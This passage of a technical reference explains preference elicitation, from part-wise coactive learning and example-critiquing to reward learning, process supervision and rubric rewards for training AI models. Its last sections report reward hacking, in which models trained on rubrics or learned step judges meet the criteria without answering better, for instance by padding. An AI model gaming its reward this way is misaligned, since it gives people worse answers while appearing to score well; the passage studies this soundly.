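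The limit is loose for small problems. For the trip, R is 2 and ‖w‖ is about 7.3. Even if the traveller always returned the best trip, the limit would take 18 rounds to fall below 7, the most they could lose. In the example, three corrections were enough.

Sometimes a program can get improvements from users' clicks without asking for them. Shivaswamy and Joachims took records of 16 students who had each answered ten questions with Google, moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, and checked the new order against relevance judgments from five other people. The new list was better about 60% of the time and worse about 10%, and most of the rest hadn't changed. This worked even for students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order.

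Clicking a link is much easier than improving a travel plan, though, because improving a plan requires thinking of a better one. *POLAR* (2022), a toolkit for learning preferences in robotics, recommends treating people's suggestions as less reliable than their comparisons. This is modeling advice, not a measured error rate.

### Improving one part at a time

Dragone and colleagues, whose worry about overloading people appeared in the previous section, developed a part-wise version. It has five steps:

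1. Pick a part at random, such as one day of a weekly plan.
2. Find the best settings for that part under the current weights, keeping everything else fixed.
3. Show the part with whatever context the person needs to judge it.
4. Ask the person to improve the part, or to leave it alone if they can't.
5. Correct the weights as before, but only those that concern this part.

The context might be the days before and after, if the person likes to alternate museums and beaches. For something that depends on the whole solution, such as the cost of furnishing a house, a summary can be enough ("you have used 80% of the budget"). The context serves the same purpose as the fixed neighbours in the GAI method, but its settings come from the current solution instead of a reference solution. The person also doesn't have to answer separate questions about complete solutions to put the parts on one scale.

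When the program chooses settings in step 2, it counts a feature that belongs to two parts for only one of them. For example, the preference for alternating museums and beaches on days 3 and 4 might affect its choice for day 4 but not for day 3. The person can still consider the feature when making an improvement, but the program can't always use that information to correct its weights.

The guarantee includes a term for what the program ignores:

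average loss on the parts ≤ 2 × D × S × ‖w‖ / (α × √T) + Z / α

D is the largest value any feature can take, S is the largest number of features in any part, and Z is the average gain that the program missed by ignoring shared features. The loss on a part is how much the person could gain by changing that part alone. The first term shrinks with more rounds, but the second need not. Dragone and colleagues conclude that the loss on the parts approaches zero, which follows only if the ignored effects also average out to zero.

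The program can stop once it has gone through all the parts twice and the person has changed none of them. The solution is then a *local optimum*, meaning that no change to a single part would improve it.

Dragone and colleagues tested the method on three problems, with 20 simulated users for each:

| Problem | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 grid of yes/no choices | four 2-by-2 blocks | after enough rounds, about as good as learning from whole solutions |
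| Week of sports training with 35 time slots | seven days | low utility loss within about 50 rounds |
| Furnishing a hotel | 15 rooms | utility loss cut to about a tenth in about 100 rounds |

Only the grid problem provides a direct comparison with learning from whole solutions. Its features record whether neighbouring squares differ, and the method performed well even though a third of these features (8 of 24) compare squares in different blocks. Dragone and colleagues considered learning from whole solutions impractical for the other two problems, for both people and the solver. The hotel result amounts to about seven questions per room.

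The simulated users always found an improvement of the required quality. In the training and hotel problems, closing 30% of the gap worked about as well as closing 50%, while closing 10% was noticeably worse for the training plan. These experiments show that a program can learn from improvements to parts, if people can supply them. The claim that people find this easier than improving whole solutions is still supported only by argument.

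### Where questions about parts get stuck

A local optimum can be a bad place to stop. Suppose the program starts from 001, a trip with only a hire car. The traveller adds the train. Asked about the hotel, they stay out of the centre, because they have a car. Asked about the car, they keep it, because the hotel isn't central. The program ends at 101, which is worth 5:

| Change to 101 | New trip | Utility |
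|---|---|---|
| Drop the train | 001 | 2 |
| Move to the central hotel | 111 | 4 |
| Drop the car | 100 | 3 |

The traveller answered every question truthfully, and no further question about a single choice will help. But if the program shows 101 next to 110, the traveller picks 110, which is worth 7. The program can ask this even if it has no information about the parking problem and the traveller hasn't thought of the swap.

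A loss of 2 units is small, but a locally optimal trip can be worse than the best one by any amount. If the central hotel were worth 40 and combining it with a car lowered the trip's value by 45, trip 101 would still beat all its neighbours, but the best trip would be 38 units better.

Hard constraints can have the same effect even when the person's preferences don't interact. Suppose the traveller doesn't mind parking in the centre, but the budget rules out combining the central hotel with either the train or a car. Trip 010 is worth 4, and the only affordable single change, giving up the hotel, makes it worse. The best affordable trip, 101, is worth 5, but reaching it means swapping the hotel for both the train and the car at once, so the traveller never gets to compare the two trips.

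Larger parts would help. If the hotel and car formed one part, the traveller could swap both in one step. But somebody has to know which choices belong together, as with the groups in the GAI model, and larger parts take more work to judge.

Asking people to improve whole solutions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Someone shown 101 can change two things at once but may not think to. If they try only one change at a time, they will return 101 unchanged, so α will be zero in that round and the guarantee will no longer apply.

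### Reacting to complete options

In *example-critiquing*, a person also reacts to a complete option, but only says what they would like to be different. They don't have to produce a better option or even know that one exists.

*Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2006) illustrates this with a student looking for a flat. The program first shows the cheapest place, a furnished room for 400 francs. The student asks for something unfurnished and gets a 600-franc apartment 14 minutes from the university. They ask for something within ten minutes and get an apartment for 800 francs. When they then ask for something cheaper, a program that stores only the latest request goes back to the 600-franc apartment, and could repeat this cycle forever. If it stores each request as a soft constraint, it finds an unfurnished studio for 600 francs,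 five minutes away.

The search can still stop too early, because people state wishes in reaction to the options they see. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop may see only machines weighing 3 kg and never think to ask for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add *suggestions*, options that would have a good chance of becoming the best if the person added another wish, though they aren't the best under the wishes stated so far. When the student has mentioned only price, the 600-franc studio is a good suggestion. It costs more than the room, but it would be worth considering if the student wanted a studio, an unfurnished place or somewhere closer. The method estimates these chances one attribute at a time, so the designer has to add any important combination of attributes as a separate attribute.

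A separate user study, *Evaluating Preference-Based Search Tools* (Viappiani et al., 2006), compared example-critiquing with forms that ask for preferences first and then list matching items. People using example-critiquing made almost three times as many accurate decisions, with slightly more effort. Both tools ask for preferences about parts, so the gain probably came from showing people complete options before asking what they wanted.

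Viappiani and colleagues tested their suggestions on real housing offers in an online study of 63 users. One version of the tool showed six matching flats, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. People added an average of 1.46 wishes to their initial list with suggestions and 0.64 without, in about the same number of rounds.

In a second study, 40 students used both versions, then read through all 100 flats to find their true favourite. This test is demanding, and more relevant than predicting a person's next answer, because it checks whether the students had found the best flat for them.

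| | First version used | Found their favourite | Second version used | Found their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | no suggestions | 45% | suggestions | 80% |
| Group 2 | suggestions | 72% | no suggestions | 67% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 78%" is the relative rise from 45% to 80%. Some of that rise could come from practice, although group 2 didn't improve on its second attempt. Comparing only the first attempts gives 45% against 72%, a large difference, but chance could still explain it in groups this small. People who had suggestions on their first attempt also needed fewer rounds, about four instead of between five and six.

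Both versions used example-critiquing, so the study can't show whether that method works better than choosing between pairs. It also still used some numbers, since people rated the importance of each wish from 1 to 5. But it shows that a person can express most of their preferences about parts and still benefit from seeing complete solutions.

### Asking for a reason

The program can also ask why one solution is better than another. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) adds this question to coactive learning. Its program asks for a reason only when no set of weights fits all the improvements so far, since this suggests that a feature is missing. The program then adds the reason as a new feature with a weight of zero and learns its weight from then on.

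The additive learner that couldn't fit the traveller's answers about the car could ask why the traveller removed the car from 111. If the traveller answers that parking in the centre is miserable, the learner adds "centre with car" as a feature. CLEO would have had to include this combination among its thousands of candidates from the start.

Teso and colleagues tested the program on an artificial problem with 50 features and started it with two. Its median utility loss reached zero after 41 rounds, when it had about 30 features. A learner that knew all 50 from the start needed 11 rounds, but learners with a fixed 80% of the features never reached zero. On a trip-planning problem, the program ended up with 20 to 27 features and did about as well as a learner given around 75.

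The simulated users in these tests always had a reason to give, usually an important one. Real people might give the reason that is easiest to put into words. They might also make a mistake that no weights can fit. The program could then keep asking for reasons in every round, although Teso and colleagues didn't see this happen in their simulations.

### Questions written by a language model

Teso and colleagues left open how a program would turn a spoken reason into a feature. A language model can skip that step by asking questions in ordinary language and using the answers directly to predict the person's choices. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 388 people and GPT-4, a model from 2023.

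The model had to predict one of three things: which online articles a person would want to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings they considered valid email addresses. Each person gave information in one way, for up to five minutes. The model asked some people open-ended questions ("What hobbies do you enjoy?"), asked others yes/no questions, and invented complete examples for others to accept or reject. Other people described their preferences in writing without being asked questions, and in the article task, some labelled real articles.

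Li and colleagues measured how much the information improved the model's predictions over the five minutes, so methods that improved them early scored higher. Open-ended questions did better than written descriptions and labelled articles in the article task. They also did better than written descriptions for email addresses and about as well for moral judgments. But in the email task, invented examples were the only kind of question that did significantly better than asking nothing, and written descriptions made the predictions slightly worse. After five minutes, the model's questions generally still did better than the other methods, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the questions lead to good predictions sooner, and that asking more of them eventually stops helping.

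People generally found answering the model's questions less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no. According to the abstract, answering also took less effort than labelling examples, but the only advantage reported in the results section is over writing.

People need something to react to because their written descriptions can miss some of their preferences. They rated how completely their description covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

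The study comes close to the comparison this reference is about, because people judged invented articles as wholes and also answered questions about hobbies, which concern only a part. But an article headline is a very small whole, and nobody compared two complete solutions.

### Asking about a few parts and inferring the rest

Five minutes of questions can't cover everything a person might care about. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people who ask an AI assistant about a headache. One is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen. The other is running a marathon the next day and wants fast relief. The answer could vary in 20 to 30 ways, such as its tone or how much safety information it includes, but each person cares about only two to four of them.

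Their program, Pep, learns from other people's complete preference profiles which preferences tend to go together. It asks a new user about one dimension, updates its estimate of what kind of person the user is, and uses that estimate to pick the next question. After five questions, it predicts the whole profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer. The user replies to each question with a rating from 1 ("strongly avoid") to 5 ("strongly prefer") or with "no preference", so Pep does ask for scores on parts, but only a few coarse ones.

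The table shows how well the final answers suited simulated users, on a scale where a generic answer scores 0% and an answer based on the user's full profile scores 100%.

| Type of problem | Average person's preferences, no questions | Questions learned by reinforcement learning | Pep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 73.2% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Mathematical | 74.3% | 76.2% | 80.1% |
| Social | 82.1% | 71.3% | 87.3% |
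| Common sense | 72.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% |

Assuming that everyone has average preferences scores 75.5% without asking anything. Pep's five questions raise that by about five points, to 80.8% on average. Bose and colleagues emphasize the larger gain over reinforcement learning, which scores 68.5%. Most of the improvement comes from inferring other preferences from the answers, since choosing the questions at random needed only one extra question to do as well. Without the links between preferences, the questions barely helped.

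The method is riskiest for people with unusual combinations of preferences, because they may never be asked about the preference that makes them different. The tests probably understate this problem, since Bose and colleagues left out preferences held by three or fewer of the 50 users for a task.

Links between preferences also differ from interactions. Pep could learn that people who like central hotels rarely want a car, and stop asking about cars once the traveller has chosen the centre. But this traveller wants a car only if the hotel is outside the centre. A profile with one rating for the hotel and another for the car can't record that, however accurately the program infers both.

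## Whole answers or single steps in the training of AI models

Developers who train AI models also have to choose between judging wholes and judging parts. A judge, who may be a person or another model, can say which of two complete answers is better, or can mark the individual steps of one answer. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusts the model so that it earns more reward. Most of the terms used so far have a counterpart:

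| In the trip example | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | A complete answer, or a complete sequence of actions |
| Partial choice | One step |
| Local score | The reward for that step |
| Utility | The sum of the step rewards |

The steps happen in order, unlike the choices in the earlier trip examples. The reward for a step can depend on the *state*, the situation that earlier steps have produced, so a plain sum of step rewards can include some interactions between steps. For example, checking in to a central hotel can get a lower reward if the traveller has arrived by car.

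### Learning step rewards from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one. The researchers assumed that every step has a hidden reward and that people's choices depend on the totals:

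P(A over B) = exp(total reward of A) / (exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B))

In the *Bradley–Terry model*, a person picks A 88% of the time if A's total reward is 2 units higher than B's. The program looks for the step rewards that make people's answers most probable, then learns to act in ways that maximize those rewards. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which leaves a 5% chance of a wrong answer however large the difference in total reward is.

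The resulting step rewards can look strange. Suppose the traveller first takes the train or drives a hire car, then checks in to a central or outer hotel. These choices give four of the eight original trips.

| Step | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the train | 3 | 3 |
| Drive | 2 | 8 |
| Central hotel after the train | 4 | 4 |
| Outer hotel after the train | 0 | 0 |
| Central hotel after driving | −1 | −7 |
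| Outer hotel after driving | 0 | −6 |

Both versions give totals of 7 for trip 110, 3 for 100, 2 for 001 and 1 for 011, so they predict the same answers to every comparison of complete trips, including how often the traveller will pick the worse one. But driving is the worse first step in version A and by far the better one in version B.

This kind of change is called *potential shaping*:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

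Here Φ gives each state a number, and γ, the discount on later rewards, is 1 in this example. Φ is 6 for having arrived by car and 0 for every other state, so the driving step gains 6 units and the hotel step loses 6. Value moved between overlapping groups in the GAI model in much the same way.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what stays ambiguous even after unlimited comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the person's errors exactly, comparisons of complete sequences determine the step rewards except for potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state, and the rewards for steps that can never occur.

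### Which differences matter

Neither ambiguity changes the best behaviour if the program plans ahead and adds up the rewards. It recommends the train and the central hotel under both versions. A program that always took the step with the highest reward would drive under version B and end up with a trip worth 2. So learned step rewards are not local scores that the traveller could check one by one.

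Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is also harmless, as is any other change that keeps the same best actions in every state. For example, if the reward for choosing the central hotel after driving were −12 instead of −1, trip 011 would be worth −10 instead of 1, but 110 would still be the best trip and 011 the worst.

That change matters when chance is involved. Suppose the traveller has to book the central hotel before finding out whether the trains are running, and there is an even chance that they will have to drive. Booking it is worth 4 on average if trip 011 is worth 1, and −1.5 if trip 011 is worth −10. Driving to an outer hotel is worth 2 for certain. The order of the four trips is the same in both cases, so the program can't work out which hotel to book from the comparisons of a traveller who never makes a mistake. Skalse and colleagues single out error-free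 comparisons because the frequency of errors can reveal how large a difference in value is.

A change of task can also reveal the ambiguity. If the traveller takes a day trip and needs no hotel, version A correctly ranks the train above driving, by 3 to 2, but version B ranks driving first, by 8 to 3. Version B's 6 extra units for driving no longer cancel, because there is no hotel step to subtract them.

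Comparing shorter pieces would have revealed the difference. If asked about the first step alone, the traveller would pick the train 73% of the time under version A and the drive 99% of the time under version B. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of fragments of every length determine the reward of every possible step. But the proof assumes that the person judges each fragment only by the rewards inside it, and a traveller comparing the train with the drive will probably think ahead to the parking.

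Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the racing game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, although the game gives points only for overtaking. In this case it helped, because the program learned more easily from people's answers than from the game's score.

### Why Christiano and colleagues used short clips

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially with the robots. They report this from experience and give no measurements. They had a second reason from tests with simulated answers, in which learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores for the robots, whose rewards vary widely in size. Neither method was consistently better in the Atari games.

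The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to answer. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed a while just to understand very short clips, but beyond a certain length, their response time grew steadily with the length of the clip. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips in that range. They also tried single frames, with simulated answers, and found that these would have required many more comparisons.

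Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole sequences. Christiano and colleagues, who used short clips, collected about a hundred times as many comparisons on more complex tasks, with less than ten times as much of people's time. The best size for a question may therefore lie between a single step and a complete solution. It probably varies with the task, since short clips of the Atari game Q*bert seem to have confused people, and the program trained on their answers never learned to finish the first level.

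In most of these tasks, people's answers were 50 to 100 percent as useful as simulated error-free answers. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves, which took less than an hour. Nobody had written a formula for a good backflip, and scoring each movement of each joint would have been impractical.

### Marking final answers or marking steps

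In mathematics, a program can check a final answer, but checking the steps used to require people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using primary-school word problems. Some models learned by reinforcement from final answers alone, and others by imitating solutions that people had written. For each problem, the model produced 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. People then checked the steps of solutions that had reached the right answer.

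| Model learned from | Solution selected by | Wrong final answer | Right answer, but with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

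Feedback on final answers was almost as good for getting the answer right, but it left many more faulty solutions behind correct answers.

The last two rows are the closest comparison of the two kinds of label, and their results hardly differ. The figures for wrong steps are also very uncertain. They range from 0.6% to 8.3% in the fourth row and from 0.5% to 6.5% in the fifth, depending on whether one or both checkers had to find a mistake. The step labels came from a small dataset of 1,560 solutions in which people marked the first major mistake, and the reward model in the last row was trained on final answers before it was trained on these labels.

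Uesato and colleagues also found that the reward model trained on final answers matched people's step labels more closely than the final-answer labels it was trained on. The model had therefore learned something about individual steps from labels on whole answers, perhaps because a wrong step was the easiest clue to a wrong answer.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more step labels on much harder problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 98% each gets an 82% probability of being free of mistakes. Given many solutions to each test problem from a model based on GPT-4, the reward model picked a correct one for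 78.2% of the problems.

On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on steps. The model trained on final answers had about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the step model learned from solutions labelled by people, most of which looked convincing but had a wrong final answer.

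Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions. Having people label the solutions would have cost too much, so the large reward model labeled them instead. Training on step labels gave clearly better results than training on whole-solution labels at every dataset size, even when the large reward model supplied both. The researchers think Uesato and colleagues got different results because they had so few step labels.

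They also explain that step labels help by showing where a mistake is. If a solution has ten steps and a wrong answer, a label on the whole solution shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Pointing to the first wrong step can add as much as 3.3 bits of information. This can take little extra work, because people who have no answer to check against must look for mistakes anyway to judge whether a solution is correct.

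### A correct step is not a matter of taste

These experiments give little evidence about whether the traveller can score a hire car, though people often cite them in favour of feedback on parts. A step in a calculation is right or wrong whoever checks it, so Lightman and colleagues could give prospective labellers 30 test problems and reject those who agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. Researchers have no such answer key for how much someone likes central hotels.

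A person can also check a calculation step by looking only at the problem and the earlier steps, whereas the value of a hire car depends on a hotel the traveller may not have chosen yet. Nobody had to decide how much each step was worth, since one mistake makes the whole solution wrong, but the traveller has to say whether a good hotel makes up for a bad journey.

The neutral label, used for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful, is the closest thing in the data to a judgment of taste. Lightman and colleagues postponed deciding how to treat these steps and eventually counted them as correct.

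### What whole-outcome labels cost in theory

Step labels are expensive, so it matters whether a program could learn the same thing from labels on wholes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, under certain conditions, it needs only moderately more data. Their program fits step rewards whose sums match the total rewards in the data. Its error in predicting the value of any way of acting is then at most proportional to

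√(H³ × C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of labelled sequences, N the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, as the largest factor by which any step is more frequent under the new way of acting than in the data.

This works because many sequences reach the same state by different routes. Errors in the step rewards could cancel within one sequence, but if the error up to that state varied from route to route, the same later steps couldn't cancel it every time.

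The guarantee holds only if the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and the true step rewards are among those the program considers. The data must also come from a fixed collection that covers every step the program might take. Suppose each of ten steps has two options, chosen at random in the data. A particular sequence appears on average once in 1,024 tries, but each option appears half the time, so C is only 2.

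This usually doesn't apply to language models, because their state is the entire text so far. The last step of a particular answer is therefore as rare as the answer itself. In the ten-step example, C would rise from 2 to 1,024, and it would double with every further step. Jia and colleagues point out this problem in their discussion of training on preferences. Their result is therefore more useful for robots, which can reach the same position in many ways, than for the language models that prompted the question.

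They prove a similar result for comparisons of whole sequences, but its error limit contains the factor V × e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total. For the trip, where V = 7, this factor is more than 8 million. This is a worst-case limit, but the exponential growth comes from the Bradley–Terry model itself, because when one option wins almost every time, the answers barely show how much better it is.

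Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how many sequences are needed when labels are numerical. With one label per sequence, the number grows as H⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps in a sequence and ε is the acceptable loss. With a label on every step, it grows at least as fast as H³/ε². For ten-step sequences, this suggests that labelling only whole sequences requires about ten times as many of them, ignoring constants. But labelling every step requires ten labels per sequence, so the total number of judgments could be about the same. Whether steps are worth labelling would then depend on how long a person takes to judge one.

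This holds when step rewards add up. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, where the number of labelled sequences needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With 20 steps, a program may need more than 260,000 of them to come reliably close to the best result. It is like guessing the combination of a lock that shows only whether it has opened. Lightman and colleagues also required every step to be right in their mathematics solutions, which may be part of the reason step labels helped them so much. A trained language model starts with a fair chance of success, though, so its position is much better than in this worst case.

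These results concern data collected in advance. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that whole-outcome labels can also be nearly as good as step labels when a program gathers its own data as it learns. But they construct two-step problems in which learning from whole-outcome labels requires a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features, while learning from step labels requires roughly the square of the number of features. They also show that fitting the rewards first and planning afterwards can keep the program from ever collecting the data it lacks.

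These theorems are about ideal labels. No person or model judged anything, and the theorems don't show how accurately people judge single steps or whole answers.

### Turning labels on wholes into rewards for steps

Developers can avoid paying people to label steps by having a program check final answers and using the results to estimate how much each step improves the chance of success. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) scores each step by how often a model that continues from there reaches the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) first trains a model on final answers to estimate the chance of success, then looks for steps after which the estimate falls.

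Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding a step for the *change* it makes to the expected outcome (its *advantage*) preserves the best behaviour, while rewarding it for the expected outcome itself may not. Suppose that no buses run at night, so missing the central hotel after a train journey now earns −20, and that the program makes its estimates by choosing each step at random.

| Trip | True total | Sum of expected outcomes | Sum of changes |
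|---|---|---|---|
| Train, central hotel | 7 | −1 | 8.75 |
| Drive, outer hotel | 2 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Drive, central hotel | 1 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Train, outer hotel | −17 | −25 | −15.25 |

Adding up the expected outcomes counts the hotel twice, once as a risk during the train journey and again on arrival, so the program drives. Adding up the changes instead gives a total that is always 1.75 too high, and the program takes the train.

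More recent methods rely even more on the model. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason about a solution and then predict whether it is correct, and rewards it only for the accuracy of its prediction. The model gets better at spotting wrong steps as a side effect. This should work when the outcome depends on whether the steps are valid and the model can't predict the outcome without thinking about them.

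Step rewards of this kind have known weaknesses. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can learn to exploit flaws in a learned step judge without reasoning any better, and *BioPRM* (2026) notes that two benchmarks have exposed the limits of such judges. For models that act as agents, a single action often isn't clearly right or wrong, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that estimates an action's value from the eventual outcome. This is much the same problem as the traveller had with the hire car, and the solution is to start by judging the whole.

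### Rubrics

An answer also has parts that aren't steps, such as its accuracy, tone and length. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a particular question, and a language model usually judges whether an answer meets each one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the standard formula:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. This is the additive model from the section on local scores, and it has the same drawbacks. If a rubric has three criteria about the hotel and one about the train, all with equal weights, the hotel counts three times as much as the train, whether or not the traveller agrees.

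*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argues for rubrics on the grounds that reward models trained on whole-answer preferences tend to rely on superficial features. It also reports that rubrics help smaller judge models match human preferences, which makes sense if narrow questions are easier for a weak judge. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one group combined rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with definite answers, and this worked better than either alone.

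A model can meet every criterion in a rubric and still write a worse answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on rubrics beat their untrained versions when judges used the rubric. When similar judges compared the answers without it, they preferred the untrained versions, and no trained model won more than 37.6% of the comparisons. The judges were all language models, so the result shows a conflict between two ways of asking a model, and people might have agreed with either verdict.

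Better judges solved only part of the problem. They are less likely to give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, but they can't penalize faults that the rubric leaves out, such as padding or irrelevant detail. For example, if a rubric gives travel plans points for mentioning the budget, the weather and parking, a model soon learns to mention all three in every plan, even when they matter little to the traveller.

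Rubric Dropout tries to prevent this by hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that this leaves the rubric's gaps in place, and tries to repair them before training starts. It also cites evidence that reward models have a similar weakness. Beyond a certain point, training a model to score higher on a learned reward model makes its answers worse by the standard of a better reward model, so asking people about whole answers doesn't prevent the problem by itself.

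Some developers now combine the two approaches. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has a model compare two answers using criteria chosen for that pair, instead of scoring each answer against a fixed list. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) starts from recorded preferences between whole answers. One model writes a rubric, another uses it to predict which answer was preferred, and both receive a reward when the prediction is right.

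Like CLEO, the second method uses comparisons of complete solutions to find out which features matter, but the model can write new criteria in ordinary language and doesn't need a catalogue. If both answers in every pair are padded, though, the preferences won't lead it to write a criterion against padding.
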